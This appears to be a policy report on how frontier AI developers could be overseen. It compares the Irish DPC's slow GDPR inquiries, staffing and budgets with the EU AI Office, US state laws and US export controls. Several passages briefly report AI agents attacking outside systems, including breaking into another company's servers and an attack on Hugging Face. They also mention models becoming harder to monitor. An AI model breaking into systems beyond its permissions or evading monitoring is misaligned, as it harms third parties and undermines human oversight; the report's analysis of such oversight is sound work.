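In a network, the developer's home state could focus its pressure on the lead authority's government. If the lead authority then softened its draft decision, the other authorities could object and have it strengthened, as they did with WhatsApp's fine. They would find it much harder to intervene if the lead authority quietly decided not to open a case.

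A central body has the most bargaining power, because few developers would give up the whole EU market. But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, so the officials deciding whether to fine a developer work for the same institution that another government may be asking to drop the fine. An independent EU agency would be better protected from this pressure. In either case, the law could let national authorities keep short-term emergency powers in their own countries, so that pressure on the central body could not stop everyone from acting.

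None of these bodies could do much about a training run in the United States if the US government told the developer not to cooperate. They could demand documents, fine the developer's European subsidiary and keep the model out of the EU. The threat of exclusion puts strong pressure on a developer that wants to sell its model, but much less when the danger comes from a model that only the developer's staff use. A regulator in the developer's own country could get access to the computers, but only if that country's government wanted it to.

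An international body would be one way to involve the home state. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, for such a body to monitor AI safety. A reluctant government would have to concede less to a body that only monitored than to one that could issue orders. Even so, President Trump said in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

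## Staff, money and the time cases take

Consumer groups in seven countries complained about Google's location tracking in November 2018. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined the company €403 million for it in September 2026, almost eight years later.

### Google's location tracking and Tinder's download tool

*Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the groups relied on Norwegian Consumer Council research into how Google's design steered people into leaving tracking on. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) already knew about the problem, because it had sent Google questions and asked for an urgent response in August 2018, just after an Associated Press story (Data Protection Commission, 2018). Yet the DPC opened its inquiry only on 4 February 2020, more than 14 months after the complaints.

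The inquiry examined Google's conduct from May 2018 until the inquiry opened. The Data Protection Commission (2026) found that Google had used location data unlawfully and unfairly in two account settings, kept it too long, and told people too little. Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated", according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). But the DPC gave Google six months to comply, which suggests it did not think the updates had fixed everything. Three other DPC inquiries into Google were still open.

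The Tinder case looks simpler. Tinder described its Download My Data tool as a way for users to request a copy of their data. The tool left out some kinds of data, which Tinder didn't tell users, and only summarised others. The DPC opened an inquiry in January 2020. In November 2026 it fined Tinder's operator €11 million and gave it three months to comply. Smalley (2026) reported in *Match fined $10 million for alleged Tinder privacy violations* that tens of thousands of people used the tool during the inquiry.

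The European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026) dates the final decision to 13 November, which would mean Tinder went to court within three days. The Irish Times gave the date as 13 October, which implies that Tinder took five weeks.

### How long other cases took

Two slow inquiries could be exceptions, so here are nine for which both dates are known:

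| DPC inquiry | Opened | Decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder's download tool | January 2020 | November 2026 | 6 years 10 months |
| Ransomware at Tullamore hospital | October 2019 | June 2026 | 6 years 8 months |
| Google's location tracking | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| TikTok's transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
| WhatsApp's privacy information | December 2018 | August 2021 | 2 years 8 months |
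| Microsoft's reply to a data request | May 2023 | September 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
| Health service's paper records | May 2024 | August 2026 | 2 years 3 months |
| Scraping of Facebook users' data | April 2021 | November 2022 | 1 year 7 months |
| Children's hospital records in Tallaght | August 2025 | By October 2026 | Under 1 year 2 months |

The median inquiry in the table took two years and eight months. Most of these are cases that the DPC chose to publicise, so the sample is not random. The table also leaves out the wait before an inquiry opens. The person who complained about Microsoft had asked for their data in August 2020, five years before the decision. The DPC fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 over a breach that Meta had reported in September 2018 (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

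Ordinary complaints are quicker, but many still wait a long time. Of the 2,569 complaints that the Data Protection Commission concluded in 2025, 1,691 had arrived before that year. More complaints entered the process during the year than the commission concluded, so the backlog grew by about 800.

Few cross-border complaints lead to a formal decision. The DPC received 315 valid ones in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Of the 208 it concluded that year, 163 ended in an amicable resolution, in which the company satisfies the person who complained, and six ended in a formal decision.

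### How often a case ends in a fine

According to *Data Protection Day* (2025), by the privacy group noyb, only 1.3% of cases before the EU's data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The group used the EDPB's statistics to compare the number of fines with the number of complaints and investigations that the authorities began themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%. Ireland's was 0.26%, France's 0.10% and the Netherlands' 0.03%.

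The low rate of fines is partly what we should expect from a fair authority, since many complaints are trivial or unfounded, as staff told FRA. The rate also ignores the size of fines, so Slovakia ranks first even though its fines are mostly small. noyb contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with its 3.7 million speeding tickets, but speeding is easier to prove than a data protection violation because a camera can record it instantly.

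*5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), by the Irish campaign group ICCL, instead counts the measures in the EDPB's register of final decisions in cross-border cases. Of the 159 measures by late 2022, 64% were reprimands. This count avoids the problem of unfounded complaints, since an authority that issues a reprimand has found a breach.

The ICCL also objected that 83% of cross-border complaints to the DPC ended in an amicable resolution. According to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says irish association*, the EDPB's guidelines advise against this for repeat offences or cases that affect many people. The DPC replies that settling a complaint "can often be the optimal outcome for an individual". That is true for someone who only wants a copy of their data, but a settlement contains no finding of breach, so the next person with the same problem may have to complain too.

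### Staff and budgets

The DPC's staff grew from 196 at the start of 2023 to 295 at the start of 2026. Its funding in 2025 was €29.12 million, about two-thirds of it for pay. For 2026 it asked the government for an increase of roughly €10 million and got one of about €3 million, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025).

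In its request, the DPC complained of an "(unfair) narrative" about its record on large technology companies. It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone, while the DPC had 280 staff and €29.4 million for all its work. The comparison supports its case, but money was not always the obstacle, since the DPC had not spent its full budget in some earlier years. In 2025 a government department told it to pause recruitment for four to six weeks, which the DPC said had stopped it from hiring more people. The pause is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule that an authority chooses its own staff.

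Other authorities have also grown. Those in the European Economic Area had a combined budget of €326.7 million in 2022, about twice as much as in 2016. That is still well below the DPC's fine on TikTok. The Dutch authority had almost €37 million in 2023, more than the DPC had in 2025, although the DPC is responsible for most of the largest companies.

The authorities spend much of this money on complaints, which the GDPR requires them to handle. About a quarter of the DPC's staff deal with complaints directly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). New cases rose by 45% in 2025, partly because people were using AI to write long submissions. Austria's authority tried to limit how many complaints each person could make, but the Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that an authority cannot refuse complaints because of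 their number alone.

Technical staff are especially scarce. Authorities lose them to private employers, and FRA's interviewees said that civil service competitions tend to attract generalists. Several also said their authorities were mostly unprepared to supervise new technologies such as AI. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, and the DPC has since advertised for "regulatory technologists" at two grades.

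### Why cases take so long

There are five common explanations for why data protection cases take so long: too few staff, companies' rights to defend themselves, cooperation between authorities, litigation, and reluctance to act. The case of the hospital in Tullamore helps to distinguish between them.

Staff there detected a ransomware attack on the laboratory system in November 2018. The DPC opened an inquiry in October 2019, and its investigators finished their reports in March 2021. The DPC then took four years and nine months, until December 2025, to send the health service a draft decision. The fine was only €300,000. The file most likely sat waiting for someone to write the decision, since no other country's authority had to approve the draft and the health service is not a technology company that Ireland might be afraid of losing. The DPC had a single commissioner until 2024, which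 may have made the backlog worse.

Companies' rights to comment and object explain less of the time cases take than one might expect. Companies can comment on a draft before it becomes final, but this stage took only six months in the Tullamore case and about eight in a case about Permanent TSB, an Irish bank. A large technology company could submit more documents and object to more steps, but even Meta's court challenge to a preliminary draft lasted only about five months.

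Cooperation with other authorities is not the main cause of delays either. In the Microsoft case, the DPC sent its draft to the other authorities, received an objection from one of them, and revised the draft, all within two years and four months of opening the inquiry. Cooperation also takes staff time, which is less visible. The DPC attended more than 140 EDPB meetings in 2025 and regularly answered requests from other authorities.

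Most litigation starts after the decision, so it delays payment of fines far more than it delays the inquiry. But it also occupies lawyers who could otherwise be writing new decisions, and FRA's interviewees described court cases as costly.

Campaigners tend to blame weak enforcement on the authorities' reluctance to act rather than a lack of resources. noyb noted that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and said that noyb's own litigation led to almost 40% of the value of all GDPR fines up to 2023. The ICCL also argued that resources were not the problem, since budgets had doubled. Neither argument is conclusive, because the authorities' workload grew too. A year's fines are also a poor measure of effort. The Dutch authority imposed only €1.98 million in fines in 2023, then fined Uber €290 million in 2024.

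Reluctance would help explain why the DPC waited 14 months to open the Google inquiry and why its early drafts were softer than other authorities wanted, but it does not explain Tullamore. Still, an understaffed office has to let some cases wait, and its choice of cases may reflect reluctance as well as a shortage of staff. The best way to distinguish reluctance from a staff shortage would be to see how many hours the DPC spent on each case, but no such figures have been published.

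If understaffing was the main cause of delay, cases should be getting faster now that the DPC has 50% more staff. The recent cases in the table did take less time, but the table includes only finished inquiries, so one that opened in 2024 can appear only if it finished within about two and a half years. The DPC has still not decided the PaLM 2 inquiry, which opened in September 2024. It will take a few more years to find out whether cases are really getting faster.

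### The EU's new deadlines

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border GDPR cases. It applies from 2 April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the others a draft decision, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also share a summary of the main issues early on, so that the others can disagree before it has finished investigating. The regulation also sets common rules on when companies and complainants can comment and which documents they can see.

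Under these limits, the DPC would have had to circulate its draft on Google by about May 2022. That would have been a large improvement, but the regulation does not cover purely national cases like Tullamore's or shorten appeals. It also would not have made the DPC open the Google inquiry any sooner. noyb argued during the negotiations that the new procedures would be too complicated and would favour companies over complainants.

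Austria's experience suggests that deadlines alone do not ensure quick decisions. Its authority has six months by law to decide a complaint, yet three years is "no exception" even for an unlawful cookie banner, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*. noyb regularly brings cases there and may see the worst ones. An authority with too few lawyers may also meet a deadline by dropping difficult cases or writing decisions that a court will overturn.

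### Keeping up with frontier models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February. The average gap was less than three months. At that pace, a developer would release about 28 models during an inquiry as long as the one into Google's location tracking, and five during an inquiry that ran to the EU's new 15-month limit.

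An overseer that opened a formal inquiry into each model would usually reach its decision when few people still used that model. It would do better to investigate practices that last from one model to the next, such as how a developer monitors its agents or decides that a risk is acceptable. A finding that a developer's monitoring was inadequate in 2026 could still matter in 2028 if the developer was still using the same system.

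An AI oversight body should handle urgent questions separately from inquiries into past breaches, with different staff and a different process for each. A decision about whether a model is safe enough to release next week cannot wait for a finding of breach, and the DPC's informal requests show that a regulator can sometimes change a company's plans within days or weeks. An inquiry into whether the developer broke the law last year can take longer, though seven years is too long. If the same people handled both, the urgent work would probably always come first and the inquiries would pile up.

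An AI oversight body should also be free to decline individual complaints. Data protection authorities have to answer complaints because they exist partly to help people enforce their own rights. An AI body would want to hear from the public and from developers' staff, but it could treat most of what they sent as information and choose which reports to pursue. This would spare it the many small cases that take up so much of the authorities' time.

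### How many people and how much computing

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of 27.5 weeks of one person's work on a single question. At that rate, an overseer that examined four such questions a year at each of five developers would need roughly 550 weeks of work a year, or between 12 and 13 people working 44 weeks each.

This is a minimum, because METR had a cooperative company and did not have to write a decision that would survive a court challenge. An overseer would also need lawyers, security staff, people to run tests, and staff on call for incidents at night. A hundred people might be reasonable. That is about a third of the DPC's size and nearly three times the 36-person team with which the EU began enforcing its rules on frontier models in August 2026. The body could be small because there are few developers, but it would need a far higher share of technical experts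 than any data protection authority has.

Pay would be the hardest part of staffing an AI regulator. The Irish Data Protection Commission's 2025 pay budget works out at about €71,000 per employee, and leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times that. A public body could not match them, but it would not have to, because some people will accept less to do work they think is important. It would probably still need an exemption from civil service pay scales. Without one, it would keep losing the specialists it trains to the companies it supervises, as several data protection authorities already do.

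The overseer would need two kinds of computing. To repeat a developer's tests, it would have to run the developer's model, which is usually safest on the developer's own machines. The law could require the developer to provide these free of charge. But to search the developer's records unobserved, the overseer should have its own computers and a model the developer did not build.

In a hypothetical budget, a hundred staff at an average cost of €200,000 each would come to €20 million. Another €20 million for computing and €10 million for offices and security would bring the total to €50 million, slightly less than the Commission's budget for the Digital Services Act. The computing figure is the least certain, since the cost of running a given model tends to fall while the number of records to search rises.

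### Who could pay

The simplest source of funding is the general budget, which Ireland uses for the DPC. This keeps the regulator from depending on the companies it supervises, but it also makes the regulator compete with other government spending. Ireland's justice minister responded to the DPC's request by citing "wider budgetary pressures", and a government that disliked an overseer's decisions could use the same explanation as a pretext for limiting its funding.

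A levy would make developers pay for their own oversight. Britain's privacy regulator gets most of its money from an annual fee on organisations that use personal data, and the European Commission charges the largest online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. If five developers split the hypothetical €50 million annual budget equally, each would pay €10 million a year, or 0.05% of turnover for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

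The Commission's fee may not exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A levy on AI developers with the same limit might raise very little, because a frontier developer can lose billions. Turnover would be a better basis, perhaps with a minimum payment for any company that trains a model above a certain size. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions against them because the Commission had set the method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. Legislators could avoid that dispute by putting the formula in the law itself.

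Because only a handful of developers would pay the levy, the overseer could lose a fifth of its budget if one left the market or refused to pay. That risk might make it hesitate to ban its largest contributor's model. The state could remove most of that pressure by collecting the levy itself and guaranteeing the overseer a fixed sum for several years, whatever the developers paid. An emergency reserve would also help, since a serious incident could use up a year's computing budget in a few weeks.

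## How existing oversight of frontier AI developers compares

Several public bodies already have some power over frontier AI developers. The EU gave oversight to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and the US federal government relies on a voluntary framework and export controls. None of these arrangements copies the data protection authority model, though the AI Office has many of the same powers.

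| | Data protection authority | AI Office | US state laws | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Complete, as the EU treaties require | None from the rest of the Commission | Elected attorneys general enforce the California and New York laws | None from the president |
| Access | Information, data, equipment and premises | Information and models, including source code | Developers' published frameworks and incident reports, plus outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Models up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees |
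| Power to halt | Corrective orders, and urgent measures for up to three months | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No express power in California or New York | Export controls |
| Fine ceiling | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million in New York, then $3 million for repeat violations | None for staying out of the voluntary framework |
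| Appeal | National courts | EU General Court, then the Court of Justice | A court decides on the penalty from the start | Very limited for export controls |
| Public reporting | Annual report required by law | Has described its requests without naming every recipient | Developers must publish their safety frameworks | Has refused to release information on the framework |

### What the AI Office can do

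Until August 2026 the AI Office depended on developers cooperating voluntarily. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined earlier that year to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. But OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* called this dependence an uncomfortable truth for Brussels.

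The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. They form a rough sequence:

1. **Information.** The office can demand documents and answers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that a refusal can lead to a fine by itself.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
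3. **Measures.** It can tell a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** The maximum is the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has access rules better suited to AI than anything in the GDPR. It lets officials ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), source code and hosting infrastructure. They can have as much access as the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they are looking at, which addresses one of the main worries about investigating on a company's own machines.

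The AI Office can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider any contract they had with a developer in the previous 12 months, along with any shared staff, owners or resources, but these ties do not automatically exclude them. The rule could still create difficulties for METR, which took no payment from Anthropic but used its tokens and worked in its offices. A stricter rule might have excluded most of the people who know how to run these evaluations.

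The AI Act gives the office no express power to enter a model provider's premises or interview its staff. However, an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the office carry out on-site inspections and accept binding commitments when it supervises certain AI systems, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Legislators could extend these powers to models and add a right to interview staff.

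### Whether it could halt a model in time

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures resemble the urgent measures in Article 66 of the GDPR, but they cover the whole EU and lack the GDPR's three-month limit, which would be worth adding.

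The Commission's power to order interim measures for general-purpose models may be open to challenge. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 does not mention such measures, and the Commission introduced them in its own procedural regulation. A developer could argue that the Commission's authority to write procedures did not allow it to give itself a new power. Meta and TikTok won their case over supervisory fees with a similar argument.

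A halt to training would be even harder to justify because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The GDPR has no equivalent exclusion, so a data protection authority can examine a company's use of personal data from the moment the company collects it. The AI Office may therefore have weaker powers than a data protection authority before a model's release, when some of the worst accidents have happened.

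Legal experts already disagree about whether the Act covers the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which drew on a Euronews report. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has affected the real world, whatever its developer was trying to test. Legislators could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends once a model reaches systems outside the developer's control.

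### The first four months

Officials quoted by Euronext said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they became public. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

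Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, explained the requests two days later. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not say who had received the safety questions, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

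On 1 September, Virkkunen said in a written statement that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

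Since then the office has mostly asked more questions. Bot Mutiny reported in October that the office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. By late November it was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

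The AI Office took three weeks to ask for evidence. The Garante was faster, banning ChatGPT ten days after a bug exposed users' conversations, but it was stopping something that was still going on. The attack on Hugging Face was over before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. A ban would have done little about it, so asking for evidence was a reasonable first step. The AI Office was also much quicker than the DPC, which took 14 months to open its Google inquiry.

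Three European organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, Uuk reported. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. TikTok's mistaken evidence to the DPC supports their argument, since nobody found the error until TikTok did.

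Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for vigorous enforcement, predicted in July that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. By early December, four of those months had passed without a publicly reported fine or order against a model provider. The lack of fines is weak evidence of lax enforcement, because a fine imposed that quickly would probably not have survived in court. An evaluation of one leading model would be a better sign that the office can use its powers.

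### Time limits and access to the evidence

Several rules in the European Commission's procedural regulation for models could prevent delays seen in data protection. When the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings, it must allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It need not consider late replies, though it can extend the deadline. The equivalent stage took six months in the DPC's Tullamore hospital case.

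A regulator that ignores late evidence risks having its decision overturned. An Irish judge cancelled the DPC's orders against TikTok partly because the DPC had refused to consider another expert opinion. The Commission at least has a written rule to rely on, but EU judges might still object if the late evidence were important and the deadline had been short.

Developers can see the documents behind the accusations against them, with other companies' secrets removed. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file under a duty of confidentiality. This protects competitors, whose test results may be in the file, but the developer's own engineers, who are best able to spot a mistake, may never see all the evidence. In a dispute over a complicated capability test, an outside expert may need the engineers' help but be unable to explain why without disclosing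 confidential material.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. A case as slow as the DPC's inquiry into Google's location tracking would therefore still be within the time limit. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case, unlike the EU's new rules for cross-border data protection cases. The AI Office needs a deadline even more than data protection authorities do, because developers replace their models so quickly.

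The draft rules of 12 October 2026 are similar but apply to AI systems, not to the underlying models. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the ten-page draft has the same five-year and ten-year limits and would give companies full access to the file only through outside advisers. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

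Appeals may go more smoothly than in data protection. A developer challenges a Commission fine in the EU courts, so there is no second case in a national court. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine themselves, which would avoid sending the case back to the regulator, as happened when Amazon's case returned to Luxembourg's CNPD. The AI Act also expressly requires intention or negligence for a fine, so the Commission cannot overlook fault as the CNPD did.

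### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and draws on its staff (Pinto, 2025, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*). It has no separate legal existence, and its powers legally belong to the Commission. The AI Act does not prevent the 27 commissioners, who are the Commission's political leaders, from instructing the office's officials. Under the Court's reasoning on data protection, this possibility alone would rule out complete independence.

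The GDPR requires a data protection authority to have its own public budget, while the AI Office has to compete for posts within the Commission. In July the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission had proposed another 38, subject to the 2027 EU budget. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus calls for adequate resources and enough permanent experts, but a preamble creates no duty that the office could enforce.

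The commissioners also have to consider relations with Washington. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reported. That fine, an earlier one on X and the Commission's years of defending its Google Android decision show that a political institution can enforce the law against powerful companies under pressure.

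But this record cannot show whether officials dropped a weaker case to avoid a trade dispute. The Court of Justice was worried about this kind of hidden influence in the data protection cases.

Legislators could make the AI Office more independent without immediately creating a new agency. They could give its head a fixed term, protect its budget for several years, and require it to report annually to the European Parliament. They could also let the office alone decide whether a developer had broken the law, and give the commissioners a say only in the remedy. These changes would make the office harder to influence quietly, but it would not meet the GDPR's standard of independence. Its officials would still work for the Commission and might hope for promotion there, which would put them in a similar position to the managing member of Austria's old data protection authority.

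### National authorities and the German dispute

National authorities supervise many of the AI systems that companies build on general-purpose models, but governments were slow to appoint them. In late July 2025, a week before the deadline, 13 of the EU's 27 member states had not announced their choice, according to Pinto. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* counted only eight national contact points on the EU's list by March 2026. When enforcement began that August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still urged governments to designate their authorities properly and fund them.

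The 14 plans that Pinto could examine mostly relied on existing institutions and divided the work among several. Some gave their data protection authority a share and others left it out:

- **Denmark** made its data protection authority one of three market surveillance authorities, alongside its digital agency and court administration.
- **Luxembourg** proposed the CNPD as its main one.
- **Ireland** included the DPC among many others.
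- **Italy** chose its digital and cybersecurity agencies. The Garante had asked for the role.
- **Spain** created a new agency for AI supervision and kept its data protection authority separate.

The argument for using data protection authorities rests on their experience with AI and on the overlap between data protection law and AI law, which both require transparency, fairness and risk assessment. The Dutch data protection authority joined other regulators in recommending itself as the main supervisor. Longinidou sets out this case in *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?* but also warns that the authorities are already overworked and underfunded, and that a shared regulator could blur the distinction between the two laws.

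Germany's digital ministry drafted a bill that would give most AI oversight to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy and other networks. A new "Independent AI Market Surveillance Chamber" within the agency would supervise certain high-risk systems. Heise's *AI regulation* reported that Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, called the bill a "massive weakening of fundamental rights" on behalf of the state authorities. Kamp argued that EU law already required data protection authorities to supervise AI in areas such as policing and justice, so Germany could not give that role to another agency.

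The ministry can reply that the AI Act allows another body if it meets the same conditions. Kamp reads this as an exception for countries with different institutions, but the text is broader than that. The practical argument may have mattered more. Germany has 17 data protection authorities, and the head of its startup association said companies needed one strong, central supervisor. The proposed chamber is meant to keep the independence of a data protection authority without the federal structure. Its independence would depend on who appointed its members and whether the agency controlled their staff.

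These national choices matter less for frontier developers than the dispute suggests, because the AI Office now has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. It also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms. National bodies still supervise the exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border control and the courts (CADE Project). Data protection authorities can still use their GDPR powers everywhere, and market surveillance authorities must notify them of serious incidents, as Wiewiórowski told the European Parliament.

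The EU therefore required an authority with the same safeguards as a data protection authority to oversee some of the most sensitive AI that governments use, but not the models that companies supply. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is a state supervising itself, but less so for frontier models, because governments have a stake in those too.

### Three US state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which a court may set at up to $1 million per violation. A developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework.

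New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's financial regulator, which gives New York the beginnings of a specialist overseer, though the attorney general brings the court cases.

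A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Regular audits could find problems that nobody had reported. Their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and who chooses them. Unlike a public inspector, an auditor that hopes a developer will rehire it has a reason to be lenient.

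The penalties are much smaller than the EU's. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's ceiling is €600 million. A $1 million penalty would hardly affect such a developer's decisions. Bad publicity might matter more, because a court would have to find publicly that the developer broke the law or its own promises.

Attorneys general have a kind of independence that data protection authorities lack, because voters in all three states elect them and a governor cannot simply dismiss one for suing a favoured company. But they are politicians who may want higher office, so they may prefer popular cases to important ones. They depend on courts to impose any penalty, which would satisfy critics who object to regulators both investigating and deciding cases.

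The California and New York laws mainly lack a power to inspect a developer without waiting for a report or a lawsuit. If California gave an agency the powers in Article 58 of the GDPR, with a right to test models and interview staff, the agency could do things that EU regulators cannot. Several leading developers have their headquarters in the state, so the engineers and many of the records are within reach of its courts. Some problems of jurisdiction would remain, since the computers may be in Texas or Virginia, and Congress could override the state laws altogether.

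### Export controls in June 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts these events and concludes that they resulted in a licensing system in practice.

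The episode demonstrated government power more effectively than anything in the data protection record. The Commerce Department got a large American company within its own jurisdiction to withdraw two leading models for 19 days, while the DPC's order against TikTok never took effect. The department's action shows that a government with the will and a suitable law can stop a frontier developer quickly.

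Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose, however. They are meant to control what reaches foreign countries and people, and they contain no general standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. An independent authority with powers like the GDPR's would have had to identify a duty that Anthropic had broken, or an urgent danger. It would also have had to explain in writing what was wrong on 12 June and what had changed by 1 July. Other developers could then have learned what the government expected of them.

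Export control decisions are also hard to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge would not normally ask whether the decision was reasonable. The courts that annulled Amazon's and OpenAI's data protection fines examined the regulators' decisions much more freely. Without that broader review, a developer has little protection if a government misuses its export control powers.

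The threat of another withdrawal also changes the voluntary framework, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best models will think carefully before refusing access. The DPC's informal requests work in much the same way, but the law behind the threat is public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

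A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A year-long violation could cost about $91 million, which would make delay far more expensive than a single $1 million penalty would. But because the same department imposed the June restrictions, the board would need protected terms and its own right to publish to be considered independent. The bill would also need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

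### The case for keeping oversight inside government

The June episode shows the danger of unchecked executive power, but it also shows the best reason for keeping some oversight in government. A dangerous model can be a matter of national security, and the evidence may come from intelligence agencies. If a model started attacking hospitals, ministers would need to involve the police, cyber defence agencies and perhaps foreign governments within hours. A minister could direct at least some of these bodies, while an independent regulator would have to persuade them to act.

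An existing department can also start sooner. The AI Office had staff, offices and relationships with developers before its enforcement powers began. A new EU agency would need a founding law, a budget, a host country and a director. Arranging these could easily take years, and frontier AI is changing too quickly for regulators to wait that long. However, temporary arrangements tend to become permanent once officials have built careers around them.

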